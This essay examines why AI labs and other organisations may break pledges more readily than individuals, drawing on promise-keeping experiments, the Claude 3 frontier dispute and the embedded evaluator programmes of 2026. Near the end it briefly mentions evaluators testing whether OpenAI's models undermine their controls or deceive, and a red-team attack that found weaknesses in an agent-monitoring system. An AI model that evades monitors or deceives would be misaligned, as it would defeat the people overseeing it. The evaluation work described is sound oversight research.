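People who distrust company pledges often believe that an organisation will break promises most of its staff would keep in private life. This may be true because many people keep promises mainly to avoid damaging a friendship or feeling bad about letting a friend down, while a company may consider only lost money and legal trouble. The difference should be largest when one person makes a promise and other people later decide whether to keep it.

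The claim that organisations break their word more readily than people is hard to test, because the two seldom make the same promise under the same pressure. Nearly everyone can remember a company that let them down, which makes the claim easy to believe.

### Why a company might feel less bound

An organisation's promises remain in place when the staff and leaders who made them leave. Inflection joined the White House commitments in July 2023, and eight months later Microsoft hired two of its co-founders and most of its staff. Inflection was still committed to red-teaming its models, but few of the people behind that promise were there to carry it out.

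A successor may know about a promise and still not feel that she gave her word. She may also never have heard of it, especially if her predecessor made it in conversation. But turnover can't explain every broken pledge. Dario Amodei ran Anthropic when it promised in 2023 to pause, and he still ran it when it dropped that promise.

Even if nobody leaves, the person who announced a promise may not have the power to keep it. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced OpenAI's computing pledge, but other people decided who got the chips. Sutskever and Leike were asking the company to keep its word, and they had the most reason to be embarrassed if it didn't.

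Sharing a decision can also weaken guilt. Suppose nine directors vote on whether to drop a pledge, and one of them would feel terrible if her vote broke it. Her vote decides the matter only if the other eight split evenly. If each of them has a 70% chance of voting to drop the pledge, the probability of an even split is

70 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.14,

where 70 is the number of ways to choose four directors out of eight. About six times out of seven her vote changes nothing, and she can tell herself so. If every director reasons like this, the board can drop a pledge that each of them would have kept alone. Some people would feel guilty about voting for a breach even if their vote made no difference, so the arithmetic measures how good the excuse is and not how many people will use it.

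Responsibility is divided even further below the board. If a lawyer drafts the pledge, an executive announces it, a manager shortens the testing schedule and an engineer releases the model, all four could say, fairly sincerely, that they never broke a promise.

Directors' legal duty to put shareholders first is mostly an excuse for breaking promises. American courts rarely second-guess a business decision that directors made honestly and with care, and a board can easily argue that keeping its word is good for the company. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's business, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects and a public purpose named in its charter. Still, a director who thinks of herself as looking after other people's money may consider it irresponsible to spend that money on keeping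 a promise, even though she would happily spend her own.

It can also be unclear whether a company promised anything. If a friend says she will help you move house, you know who promised. If an engineer at a lab tells you over dinner that the lab would never release a dangerous model, she may be describing a policy, a plan, or her own hopes. Under the contract law rule of apparent authority, a company is bound by what someone says if the company itself gave outsiders good reason to think that person could speak for it. A chief executive can usually bind the company this way in ordinary business, but an engineer usually can't. Pledges have no such rule, so the company and outsiders can each apply whichever standard suits them.

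### Keeping a promise that someone else made

Economists have tested in the laboratory why people keep promises when they would face no penalty for breaking them. Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, had pairs of students play a trust game. In the main version, player A could end the game with five dollars each or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could take 14 dollars and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. Rolling gave B only 10 dollars but gave A 12 dollars, unless the die came up one, in which case A got nothing. So an A who got nothing could not be sure that B had been selfish.

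When the players could not communicate, 44% of the Bs chose to roll. When B could first send A a message, 67% did. Charness and Dufwenberg's explanation is that a promise leads A to expect more, and B, knowing this, would feel guilty about letting A down.

Another possible explanation is that people simply dislike breaking their word. The two explanations are hard to separate because a promise both creates an obligation and raises expectations. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated them by changing people's partners after they had made their promises. His experiment also shows how people treat a promise that somebody else made.

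He recruited 192 students in Jena, Germany, who played eight rounds, each with a new partner. The two partners exchanged short messages before either knew which of them would make the decision, and 79% of the messages contained a promise to be generous. A computer then chose one of the two to decide between keeping 14 euros and leaving the other with nothing, or keeping 10 euros and giving the other a five-in-six chance of 12 euros.

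In half the pairs, Vanberg replaced the recipient with a stranger from another pair. The person deciding knew about the switch and could read the messages her new partner had received. The new partner didn't know, and so expected as much as before. If people keep promises to avoid disappointing others, the person deciding should have treated a stranger who had received someone else's promise as well as she would have treated her original partner.

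In an experiment by Vanberg, students felt little or no duty to honour promises that someone else had made. Students paired with the person they had made a promise to chose the generous option 73% of the time. Those who had made a promise but were then paired with a stranger, to whom another student had made a promise, chose it 54% of the time, hardly more than the 52% for strangers who had received no promise. Students were more generous to the person they had promised in all six sessions, although their guesses about what their partners expected barely differed between the two cases. Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their word in itself.

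If the same pattern held in a company, staff turnover would weaken its promises. Suppose one in five executives leaves each year. The chance that the one who made a promise is still in charge after three years is 0.8³, or about 51%. If promise-makers kept their word 73% of the time and successors 54%, the company would keep it about 64% of the time, and roughly half the effect of promising would be lost.

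But the students who inherited a promise in Jena had never agreed to take it over, and had no connection with the person who made it. An executive who joins a lab can find out what it has promised before accepting the job, and then acts in the lab's name. She would probably feel more bound than the students did, though we can't tell from the experiment how much more.

A later experiment in Rome gives a better reason for doubt. It used the same switching method with 226 students, but returned to the original trust game, in which only B could send a message and A then chose whether to trust B.

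| Who was deciding, and about whom | Generous choices in Jena (both sides sent messages) | Generous choices in Rome (one side sent a message) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who had promised this partner | 73% | 74% |
| Someone who had promised another person, facing a partner with a stranger's promise | 54% | 70% |
| Someone who had promised another person, facing a partner with no promise | 52% | 59% |

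In Rome, students honoured a stranger's promise almost as often as their own, and significantly more often than they were generous to someone who had received no promise. This fits the explanation about disappointing people and is the opposite of what happened in Jena. The researchers suggest that the Jena students had made something like a deal, each promising in return for the other's promise, and that people may feel bound differently by a deal than by a one-sided promise.

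A lab's pledge looks more like the promises in the Rome experiment, because the public promises nothing in return. The people deciding in Rome were also dealing with someone who had already chosen to trust them, as an engineer does when she joins a lab because of its safety policy. If the Rome result is the better guide, a lab's new leaders might keep an old pledge provided they know that people still rely on it, and outsiders could strengthen the pledge just by reminding them. But the two experiments suggest different conclusions, so nobody should be confident about how successors behave.

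### Decisions by groups

In both of those experiments, individuals made the decisions. At a company, groups usually make them, and groups seem to behave somewhat worse.

Martin Kocher, Simeon Schudy and Lisa Spantig (2018), in *I Lie? We Lie! Why?*, had people report a die roll shown on a computer screen, so the researchers knew who lied. Higher numbers paid more, except for a six, which paid nothing. Roughly six in ten people lied when they reported alone, and almost nine in ten did so after chatting in groups of three. Groups lied about as often whether or not members' pay depended on each other's reports, so helping the group wasn't the main reason for lying. Members seem to have persuaded each other, since the chats contained more arguments for lying than for honesty, and members came away thinking that honesty mattered less in this situation than they had assumed.

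The same thing could happen in a meeting about a pledge, although the experiment tested lying about a die roll rather than breaking a promise. One person might point out that the promised test was never very informative, and another that a rival skipped it. After an hour, the breach could seem reasonable to people who would have been uneasy about it on their own. Nobody in the experiment had the job of defending honesty, whereas a lab with a safety team has people whose job is to argue against the breach, provided they are included in the meeting.

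There is much more evidence about competition. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut et al., 2003) reviewed 130 comparisons of how individuals and groups play against their own kind in games where both sides gain by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Groups were generally more competitive, especially when members had to decide jointly and when the conflict of interest was severe, as it is between labs in a race.

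The gap was also larger when the two sides could talk freely. Talking usually helps individuals cooperate, so this suggests that it helps groups much less, perhaps because each group suspects the other of lying. If so, one lab's promise to slow down might reassure another lab less than one person's promise would reassure another person. But the gap was smaller against a programmed player that returned whatever treatment it received. Groups apparently cooperate more when they expect cheating to be punished promptly, as the price view would predict.

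It is doubtful how far these results apply to companies. The students played for a few euros or dollars against people they would never knowingly meet again, in groups that had existed for minutes. A company has a history, a legal department and employees who want to keep their jobs. The experiments with promises also deliberately removed concerns about reputation to isolate the effect of conscience. They can support the claim that conscience works less well in organisations, but they can't show that organisations break more promises overall, because an organisation may have much more reputation to lose than a person does.

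The individuals in these experiments weren't especially trustworthy either. More than a quarter of Vanberg's students gained four euros by breaking a promise they had made a few minutes earlier to the person affected.

### A name that outlasts its owners

The economist David Kreps argued in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990) that a company can be more trustworthy than the people who run it. A person close to retirement has little future business to lose, so others have less reason to trust her. But if she owns a business that customers trust, she can sell it for more when she retires, so she has a reason to protect its reputation until then. Each later owner has the same reason.

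The invented lab from the earlier example would gain 300 million dollars by skipping promised tests and lose 380 million if it permanently lost people's trust. If a manager receives 1% of the lab's profits but will leave in two years, skipping the tests earns her 3 million dollars. Her share of the loss before she leaves is only about 1.3 million, so she skips them. If she instead owns 1% of the shares and will sell them when she leaves, she does better by keeping the promise. Buyers will pay less for a lab that people no longer trust, so breaking it would expose her to 1% of the whole loss, or 3.8 million.

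Many employees of AI labs are paid partly in shares, so they may bear some of the loss when their lab breaks a commitment. This holds only if the people buying their shares know about the breach. If an employee secretly skips the promised tests and sells before anyone finds out, the loss falls on whoever bought her shares.

Steven Tadelis raised a different problem in *What's in a Name?* (1999). In his model, companies' names are for sale and customers can't see when one is sold. Good names are valuable, but there is no stable outcome in which only good owners buy them, because incompetent owners also benefit from a reputation they could not have earned. Labs' names don't usually change hands, and a new chief executive is usually public news. But outsiders are much less likely to hear that a different person now decides whether a model has passed its tests, so they may go on trusting a lab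 because of people who have left.

A company can also bind itself in ways that a person can't easily copy. It can assign an officer to check that it keeps its promises, write down who must approve an exception, and let its board overrule managers who are in a hurry. Anthropic's policy, for instance, created a Responsible Scaling Officer and a way for staff to report breaches anonymously. Someone who has promised herself to exercise every morning has no such safeguards. Most people don't even keep a record of their promises, whereas Anthropic could report that it had finished a round of tests three days late.

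The same procedures can also make a breach easier. A person who breaks a promise has to admit to herself that she did it, but when a board votes to drop one, everyone involved can feel that the matter was handled properly because the right people followed the right steps. An officer who reports to the chief executive may also find it hard to oppose him. Procedures probably help most with promises that people would otherwise forget or neglect, and least with those that the leadership has decided to abandon.

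### The dispute over Anthropic and the frontier

The dispute over Claude 3 shows how hard it can be to tell whether an organisation has promised anything. When Anthropic released the models in March 2024, it wrote that being at the frontier of AI development was the most effective way to steer that development towards good outcomes. Its critics had believed that the company would stay slightly behind its competitors.

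Anthropic's much-quoted line about not "wishing" to speed up progress came from a March 2023 essay on its views, in which it explained why it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable. In the same essay, Anthropic said it had held back the first version of Claude in 2022 and released it once the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. Anthropic hadn't promised to keep acting this way, though readers could reasonably see a habit.

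The stronger evidence came from conversations. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post from later that year, reports that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, had talked to Amodei and understood that the company was committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, described his own conversation with Amodei in *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, a discussion on LessWrong. They had spoken at some length in late October 2022, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Gwern came away thinking that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only the second-best to the public, and would wait for someone else to move first.

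Not everyone had the same impression. Evan Hubinger wrote in that discussion that before he joined Anthropic he had never understood it to be ruling out advances in the state of the art. He described its early strategy as a more "amorphous" one of thinking carefully about when to release models and improving them for the sake of safety research. According to a footnote in a copy of *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, another employee, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, had said that Anthropic wanted to avoid "making things worse (advancing capabilities, race dynamics, etc)", which is a rather loose goal.

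In a leaked pitch, Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Critics thought Anthropic could not honestly have said this while telling others that it would hold back. Gwern disagreed, because a company can be far ahead in private without releasing its best model. That may be right, but it would be odd to ask investors for billions of dollars on the basis of a lead kept private.

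People also disagreed about whether Claude 3 had advanced the frontier. Anthropic's table compared its largest model with the original GPT-4, by then a year old. A newer version of GPT-4 did better than that model on every test with published scores for both, which Anthropic partly acknowledged in a footnote to the table. So Anthropic may have kept to the policy Moskovitz described while advertising its model as if the company had broken that policy.

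Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics had mistaken ordinary talk about the future for vows and then felt betrayed. In his view, most people who talk about the future are describing what they currently feel like doing, and expect to change their minds when circumstances change. He pointed out that people often say they "wish" they didn't have to do something they are about to do. He also suspected wishful thinking, including among some of Anthropic's own staff.

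The critics replied, reasonably, that they had heard the same thing from several people at the company over several years. They were reluctant to name employees who had spoken privately, so the line in the essay was only the evidence they could quote afterwards. One would expect random misunderstandings to point in different directions, but these all made Anthropic look more attractive to people worried about AI. Ngo said this evidence changed his mind somewhat. He still thought an implication was much weaker than a commitment, but said it would be more serious if an investor or employee had made a large decision because of it.

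The pattern is evidence, but the impressions may not have been independent. People in AI safety talk to each other constantly, and someone who had already heard that Anthropic planned to stay behind would have listened to Amodei with that in mind. The people who reported these impressions were also recalling conversations from a year or more earlier, and nobody has published a recording or notes. I can't weigh the evidence precisely, but I think it fits an intention that was sincerely described and later dropped at least as well as it fits deliberate deception.

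On that reading, the promise could disappear without anyone lying. A chief executive describes his current strategy to an investor in reassuring terms. Employees repeat it to friends, a little more firmly each time, and the company neither writes it down nor denies it. Then a competitor succeeds and the company changes its strategy. Since no policy exists, nobody has the job of announcing the change. When outsiders complain, employees who were not part of the original conversations answer truthfully that they know of no commitment.

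At a social event, a critic raised Moskovitz's account with several Anthropic employees. According to the critic, they said that staying behind had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have been a priority a couple of years earlier. Someone agreed that Moskovitz's belief was a bit strange, and the conversation moved on. A friend whom Moskovitz had misunderstood would have had to explain himself, but these employees had no explanation to give and no particular duty to find one.

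Anthropic eventually told a reader that it had no policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art, according to the reader's comment under the LessWrong copy of *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. It added that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably ahead when it came out. This settled what the policy was in 2024, but it did not show what Amodei had told people in 2022.

One critic would have been much less unhappy if Anthropic had said plainly that outsiders should rely only on what it had published and never treat a spoken remark, even by the chief executive, as binding on the company. Such a statement would have prevented the next misunderstanding, but it would also have made private reassurances useless for recruiting staff and raising money, so any lab has a reason to stay vague.

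Breaking the supposed promise had little visible effect. Gwern said he would probably stop sharing ideas with Anthropic for a while, and added that the company hardly needed them.

The dispute is weaker evidence for the general claim than it first appears, because Amodei gave the original assurances and also led the company when it released Claude 3, so no successor was involved. The organisation mattered only because it was unclear whether he had been speaking for it.

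### Evidence that would settle the claim

A better experiment would combine the ones above. Teams of three would make a promise under a team name, and the researchers would replace one, two or all three members before the team decided whether to keep the promise. They would tell only some of the new members that the recipient was relying on it. Individuals facing the same choice would provide the comparison.

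It would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in promise-keeping from 73% to 63%, at the usual 5% level of significance, the number of decisions needed in each condition is about

7.84 × (0.73 × 0.27 + 0.63 × 0.37) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 340.

With three people to a team, that is about a thousand people per condition, before counting the recipients. Vanberg had 192 in total.

Field evidence would be more convincing. Researchers could list companies' dated public promises and check whether the companies kept them less often after the executive who made them had left. Executives often leave because a company is in trouble, and companies in trouble break promises anyway, so the most useful cases would be those where the executive died or fell ill unexpectedly. If companies kept their promises about as often after those departures as in ordinary years, turnover would seem to matter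 much less than people assume.

An even better test would compare how well the same people keep their personal promises and their organisation's. Anthropic's co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their wealth. If they do so while their company drops burdensome commitments, that would fit the claim that organisations are less reliable than people. It would not prove the claim, because a lab that pauses falls behind its competitors, a pressure founders don't face when giving away their own money.

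## What employees, investors, governments and the public can expect from a pledge

Most people who rely on a lab's word will never have a promise they can enforce in court. Even if the lab has only described its current plans, they can still fairly expect it to warn them before it changes those plans, explain why, and not claim afterwards that nobody had reason to expect it to follow them.

### What a lab owes for a soft pledge

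Announcing a change in advance is a much smaller obligation for a lab than keeping its promise. The lab can still change its mind, and the people relying on the promise get time to react. An engineer who learns in March that her lab will drop a safeguard in June can look for another job before then. If she learns in September, she has already spent three months working for a company she would have left. California's SB 53 lets a lab publish a changed framework up to 30 days after the change, which is soon enough for someone who only wants to compare two versions of a policy, but too late for the engineer.

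A lab's reason for breaking a pledge helps people predict what it will do next. If a lab drops a test that never found anything, it may have learned that the test was useless. If it drops the test because a rival released a model first, people should expect it to give up other tests under the same pressure.

A lab does more harm by denying that it made a promise than by changing the promise without warning, because people can no longer tell which of its other statements to believe. A lab that was genuinely misunderstood can say so and admit that it sees why.

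Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes a borderline case from May 2025. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define its ASL-4 level by the time it reached ASL-3, but it released a model with ASL-3 protections before it had fully defined ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic had left the dropped promise out of that revision's main list of changes, but discussed it in a marked-up PDF linked from the same page. Anthropic later added, correctly, that its current policy defined the capabilities that would require ASL-4, but the original promise had also covered the tests that would give warning of those capabilities. People relying on the 2023 promise would not have known about the change unless they had read the revision closely.

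Labs can object that explaining themselves only attracts more attacks. During the dispute over Claude 3, critics wrote songs about Anthropic's line that it did not "wish" to speed up progress, and one person sympathetic to the company didn't blame it for saying nothing more. A critic replied that a company building something so dangerous owes people its reasons however they receive them. The critic has the better argument about what the company owes, but labs may still say less to avoid attacks. The evidence so far is mildly reassuring, because Anthropic kept publishing the goals it missed after version 3.0 of its RSP got a harsh reception, but nobody can count the statements that labs decided not to make.

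Zach Stein-Perlman, who has kept a public list of labs' commitments, suggests that labs explain what they plan to do in various situations but keep those plans clearly separate from their commitments. Outsiders would then have less excuse to be angry when a plan changed.

### Employees

Employees rely on published policy and on what recruiters and managers tell them. If a lab breaks its word, they can withdraw their work and discourage friends from applying. They are most powerful when they act together. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought back Sam Altman as chief executive, and he returned within five days. Many of them also had a financial motive, because they were about to sell shares. No safety pledge has produced a threat on that scale.

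An employee could ask for a firmer promise before she signs her contract. Executives' contracts often let them resign with severance pay if the company cuts their salary or changes their job substantially. A senior safety researcher could ask for the same right if the lab abandons a named policy or takes away her team's computing power. Few people have enough bargaining power to get such a clause, but those who do are often the people whose hiring the lab most wants to publicize.

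Employees have also won back some freedom to speak. After journalists revealed in May 2024 that OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing staff from criticising the company, it released most former staff from that promise. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked all the labs to stop using such agreements and to let staff raise concerns anonymously.

### Investors

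An investor may care about a safety pledge for its own sake, or because an accident could destroy the company. If the lab breaks the pledge, the investor can sell its shares or refuse to put in more money. Selling does the lab little harm if someone else is happy to buy the shares. Owning a large stake doesn't guarantee a say in the lab's decisions. In early 2025, Google owned about 14% of Anthropic but had no vote and no board seat.

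Investors are the group best placed to get firm terms, because they can negotiate before they hand over the money. In March 2025 SoftBank led an investment of up to 40 billion dollars in OpenAI, on terms that could cut the total to 20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. That condition had a deadline, an outcome anyone could check and a large financial penalty. An investor could make funding depend on a security standard or an outside audit in the same way.

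Microsoft and OpenAI changed their contract so that OpenAI would no longer be the sole judge of its own claims about artificial general intelligence. Under their earlier deal, OpenAI's board decided whether the company had built it, a finding that would have ended some of Microsoft's rights. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such claim. Microsoft was protecting its commercial interests, but a similar panel could also decide whether a model had crossed a safety threshold.

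Investors rarely ask for safety terms. A lab with many offers can take money from investors who don't ask for them, and an investor who cares mostly about returns may privately prefer that the lab stay free to drop a safety test.

### Governments

Governments rely on pledges to learn what labs are building and sometimes treat them as a reason to postpone legislation. If a lab breaks its word, officials can cancel contracts, refuse approvals or go ahead with the legislation. They can also ask for firm terms whenever a lab needs something from them, as California did when OpenAI wanted to restructure.

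Governments can make a pledge binding each time they buy an AI model by writing it into the contract. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to require that the language models they buy meet certain standards of political neutrality. If a supplier breaks those terms and the agency cancels, the contract must make the supplier pay the cost of removing its model. A government could use the same clause for promised safety tests. The clause would bind only companies that wanted the contract, and agencies would need someone able to judge the tests.

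The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is something between a pledge and a law. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but the duties it explains are legally binding either way. Meta refused to sign in July 2025 and still has to meet those duties.

Labs themselves have asked for more than voluntary pledges. Around the Paris summit of February 2025, Anthropic said that governments needed to enforce the transparency of labs' safety plans, which California began to do with SB 53. Dario Amodei now considers transparency laws insufficient, according to The Decoder. He wants qualified outsiders to test models for four kinds of risk, and a government agency with the power to block or withdraw models that fail. This would work much like licensing. Sanger observes that OpenAI and Anthropic currently need more government approvals for a new data centre than for the models they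 will train there.

### The public

Most people never read a lab's pledge. They hear that companies have agreed to test their models and reasonably assume that somebody is checking. They can cancel a subscription, vote for candidates who want stricter laws, or oppose a data centre near their homes.

WhatsApp's experience in 2021 suggests that customers can delay a company's plans but not change them. In January it told users to accept a new privacy policy by 8 February. After millions of people downloaded rival messaging apps, WhatsApp postponed the deadline to 15 May and tried to explain the policy better, but then went ahead with the same policy. Those users had good alternatives and were worried about their own messages, so fewer customers would probably cancel over an AI lab's broken promise about biological weapons tests.

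Most people have to rely on a statute for anything firmer than a pledge, because an individual member of the public has nothing to bargain with. Local councils have some bargaining power, since they can refuse planning permission. But a council negotiating over a data centre will mostly care about electricity and water, and would struggle to find out whether a lab was keeping a promise about its models.

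### Raising the price without a court

*How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* (Morar and Trivedi, 2023), published less than a week after the first White House signing in 2023, called for target dates, interim reports and independent audits. It also called for companies and civil society groups to work together to define the consequences of missing a standard. For instance, a lab could agree to delay its next release by a month for every promised report it failed to publish. Delay is probably a better penalty than a fine for a lab that has billions of dollars and a close competitor.

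Naming the person responsible for a promise makes it harder for anyone involved to believe that somebody else broke it. Since 2002, American chief executives have had to certify their companies' accounts personally. A lab could similarly have one executive sign a public statement before each release, confirming that the promised tests took place, and name a successor whenever that executive left. Outsiders could check a statement about completed tests, and regulators could act on it more easily than on a vague promise to run them.

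Whistleblower protection makes people more likely to find out about a breach. The lab in the invented example broke its pledge when the chance of discovery was 60%. If protected employees raised that chance to 80%, the lab's expected loss would be 304 million dollars, slightly more than the 300 million it stood to gain, so it would do better to keep the pledge.

SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report to the authorities that their lab has broken the act, for instance by ignoring its own framework. It also protects them if they report work that they reasonably believe poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. An employee who reported only that the lab had broken some other voluntary promise would have less protection, because breaking a promise isn't necessarily illegal.

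### Pledges that depend on other labs

Some precautions are expensive for a lab that takes them alone and do little good unless its rivals take them too. Stein-Perlman proposes a conditional pledge for these precautions. The lab commits to take them if it gets assurance that all the other leading labs will too, and it explains what would count as assurance.

A lab gives up almost nothing by pledging a verifiable pause that applies only if its rivals pause too. A refusal would therefore be some evidence for Karnofsky's claim that certain labs would exploit a competitor's pause. Agreement would show less, because a lab could sign while expecting that the condition would never be met. Unless the pledge explains what counts as assurance about rivals, a lab could always say that it wasn't sure enough.

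If a lab pledges to pause only if all its rivals join, the pause is unlikely to happen. Suppose the lab has five rivals and each has an independent 80% chance of joining. The chance that all five join is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the pledge required only the two closest rivals to join, the chance would be 64%, but the other three could use the pause to catch up.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, came close to proposing such a pledge on 22 November 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), he wants developers to agree on limits they would not pass until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI systems. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On OpenAI's main test, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for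 a recent model. OpenAI expects further major capabilities to appear between roughly 0.70 and 0.68.

A number is much easier to check than a word like "robust". But OpenAI calculated these figures on its own private code, and other labs use different data. Pachocki acknowledged that letting a model reason for longer makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a lab could stay within the limit and still build something more dangerous. No other developer is reported to have agreed to the idea.

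### The embedded evaluators of September 2026

Promises to let outside evaluators work inside AI labs are a good test of voluntary commitments, because the evaluators can report whether they got the promised access. On 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI companies must slow down and pledged that independent evaluators would assess Anthropic's most powerful models from inside the company. Altman promised the same for OpenAI, with "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

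Anthropic was the first to act, announcing a partnership with the consulting company Accenture on 18 September. Each company expected to contribute at least a billion dollars over five years (AFP, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). On the same day, more than 100 researchers published a letter saying that independent evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs and should never accept payment that depends on their findings. Accenture will find the first condition difficult to meet, because since December 2025 it has had a business group that helps clients adopt Claude. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its work, though it says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

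Anthropic took the stronger step on 15 October, when it gave six METR employees company hardware, desks and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

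OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, two months after Altman's promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest team whose terms have been published. The team will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them. The team's terms differ considerably from METR's at Anthropic, which Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes.

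| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| What the lab can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and, usually, model architecture | Anything that is technically infeasible to share, a security risk or protected intellectual property |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI approves staff in advance, and must know before anyone else has a substantive conversation |
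| Publishing | No veto, but Anthropic can redact narrow categories | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Using what staff say | No special rule reported | OpenAI must confirm it formally, or Apollo must establish it independently |

An employee who could speak only to approved colleagues would not think she had an employee's access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss problems with each other. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the evaluators' teams. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

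OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff. The relationships may deepen, and a limited first phase doesn't break a promise that had no deadline. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. He noticed that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. The accord asks only for an independent auditor or evaluator, so OpenAI can plausibly say it is keeping that weaker pledge. If it never explains what happened to the stronger one, it will have failed to give the notice and the reason that even a non-binding pledge deserves.

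Limited access can still be useful. In October METR reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. Under the new programme, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, setting its own priorities within the agreed limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to check whether the company's internal tests catch deception and manipulation.

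Outsiders learned within a day that the programme differed from what Altman had said, largely because the evaluators published their conditions. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain publicly what limited its work. That right may be as valuable as some of the access, because a lab can't easily advertise an evaluation as complete if the evaluator is free to say that it wasn't.

An evaluator such as METR can report only the restrictions it knows about. If nobody tells it that a system exists, it won't notice that it lacks access. Employees could point this out, so it matters a lot whom they are allowed to talk to.

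### Reading Anthropic's statement line by line

Anthropic's 15 October announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), contains several promises of varying strength. The company makes them in its own name, and no individual signs them.

It says Anthropic has "started to give employee-like access to a team from METR". This describes the present, so METR would know if it were false. METR could complain in public or leave, but leaving would mean losing access that few other organisations have. Because METR takes no money from AI companies, the risk of losing that access is probably the main pressure on it to stay on good terms with Anthropic. The word "started" does not commit Anthropic to continuing the access for any length of time.

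Anthropic's pledge that "METR will publish the results of its risk assessments" is about what another organization will do. Anthropic could break its part by blocking publication, which it says it cannot do, or weaken it by redacting too much. On 5 November, METR published its first assessment under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

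Readers can't judge whether that was justified, but they know it happened because METR had the right to disclose it and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. They have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, and critics such as the former White House adviser David Sacks have questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Still, NPR reports that the assessment has already led to calls for new regulation.

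Anthropic writes that evaluators "shouldn't hold equity in the company they're evaluating" or depend on it financially or operationally. This sets a standard but is not quite a promise. Journalists could check whether an evaluator holds shares, but people could disagree about what counts as dependence. If Anthropic paid Accenture $200 million a year, that would be about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue, but it could be a large share of the income of Faculty, the Accenture business that will do the work. Customers and governments could respond by giving Faculty's findings less weight than METR's.

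Anthropic also says that it aims "to close the gap" between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company itself understands. This is only a plan, and the statement allows much weaker arrangements. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish anything. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report, is in that tier.

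Anthropic can replace the announcement with another news post, because the RSP's rules about announcing changes apply to the RSP and not to the post. Changing METR's terms would presumably require METR's agreement, but Anthropic could also let the arrangement lapse, or put every new evaluator in the lowest tier, without editing the post. Outsiders might first notice from a gap in METR's public list of reviews, which gained entries about Anthropic on 20 October and 5 November.
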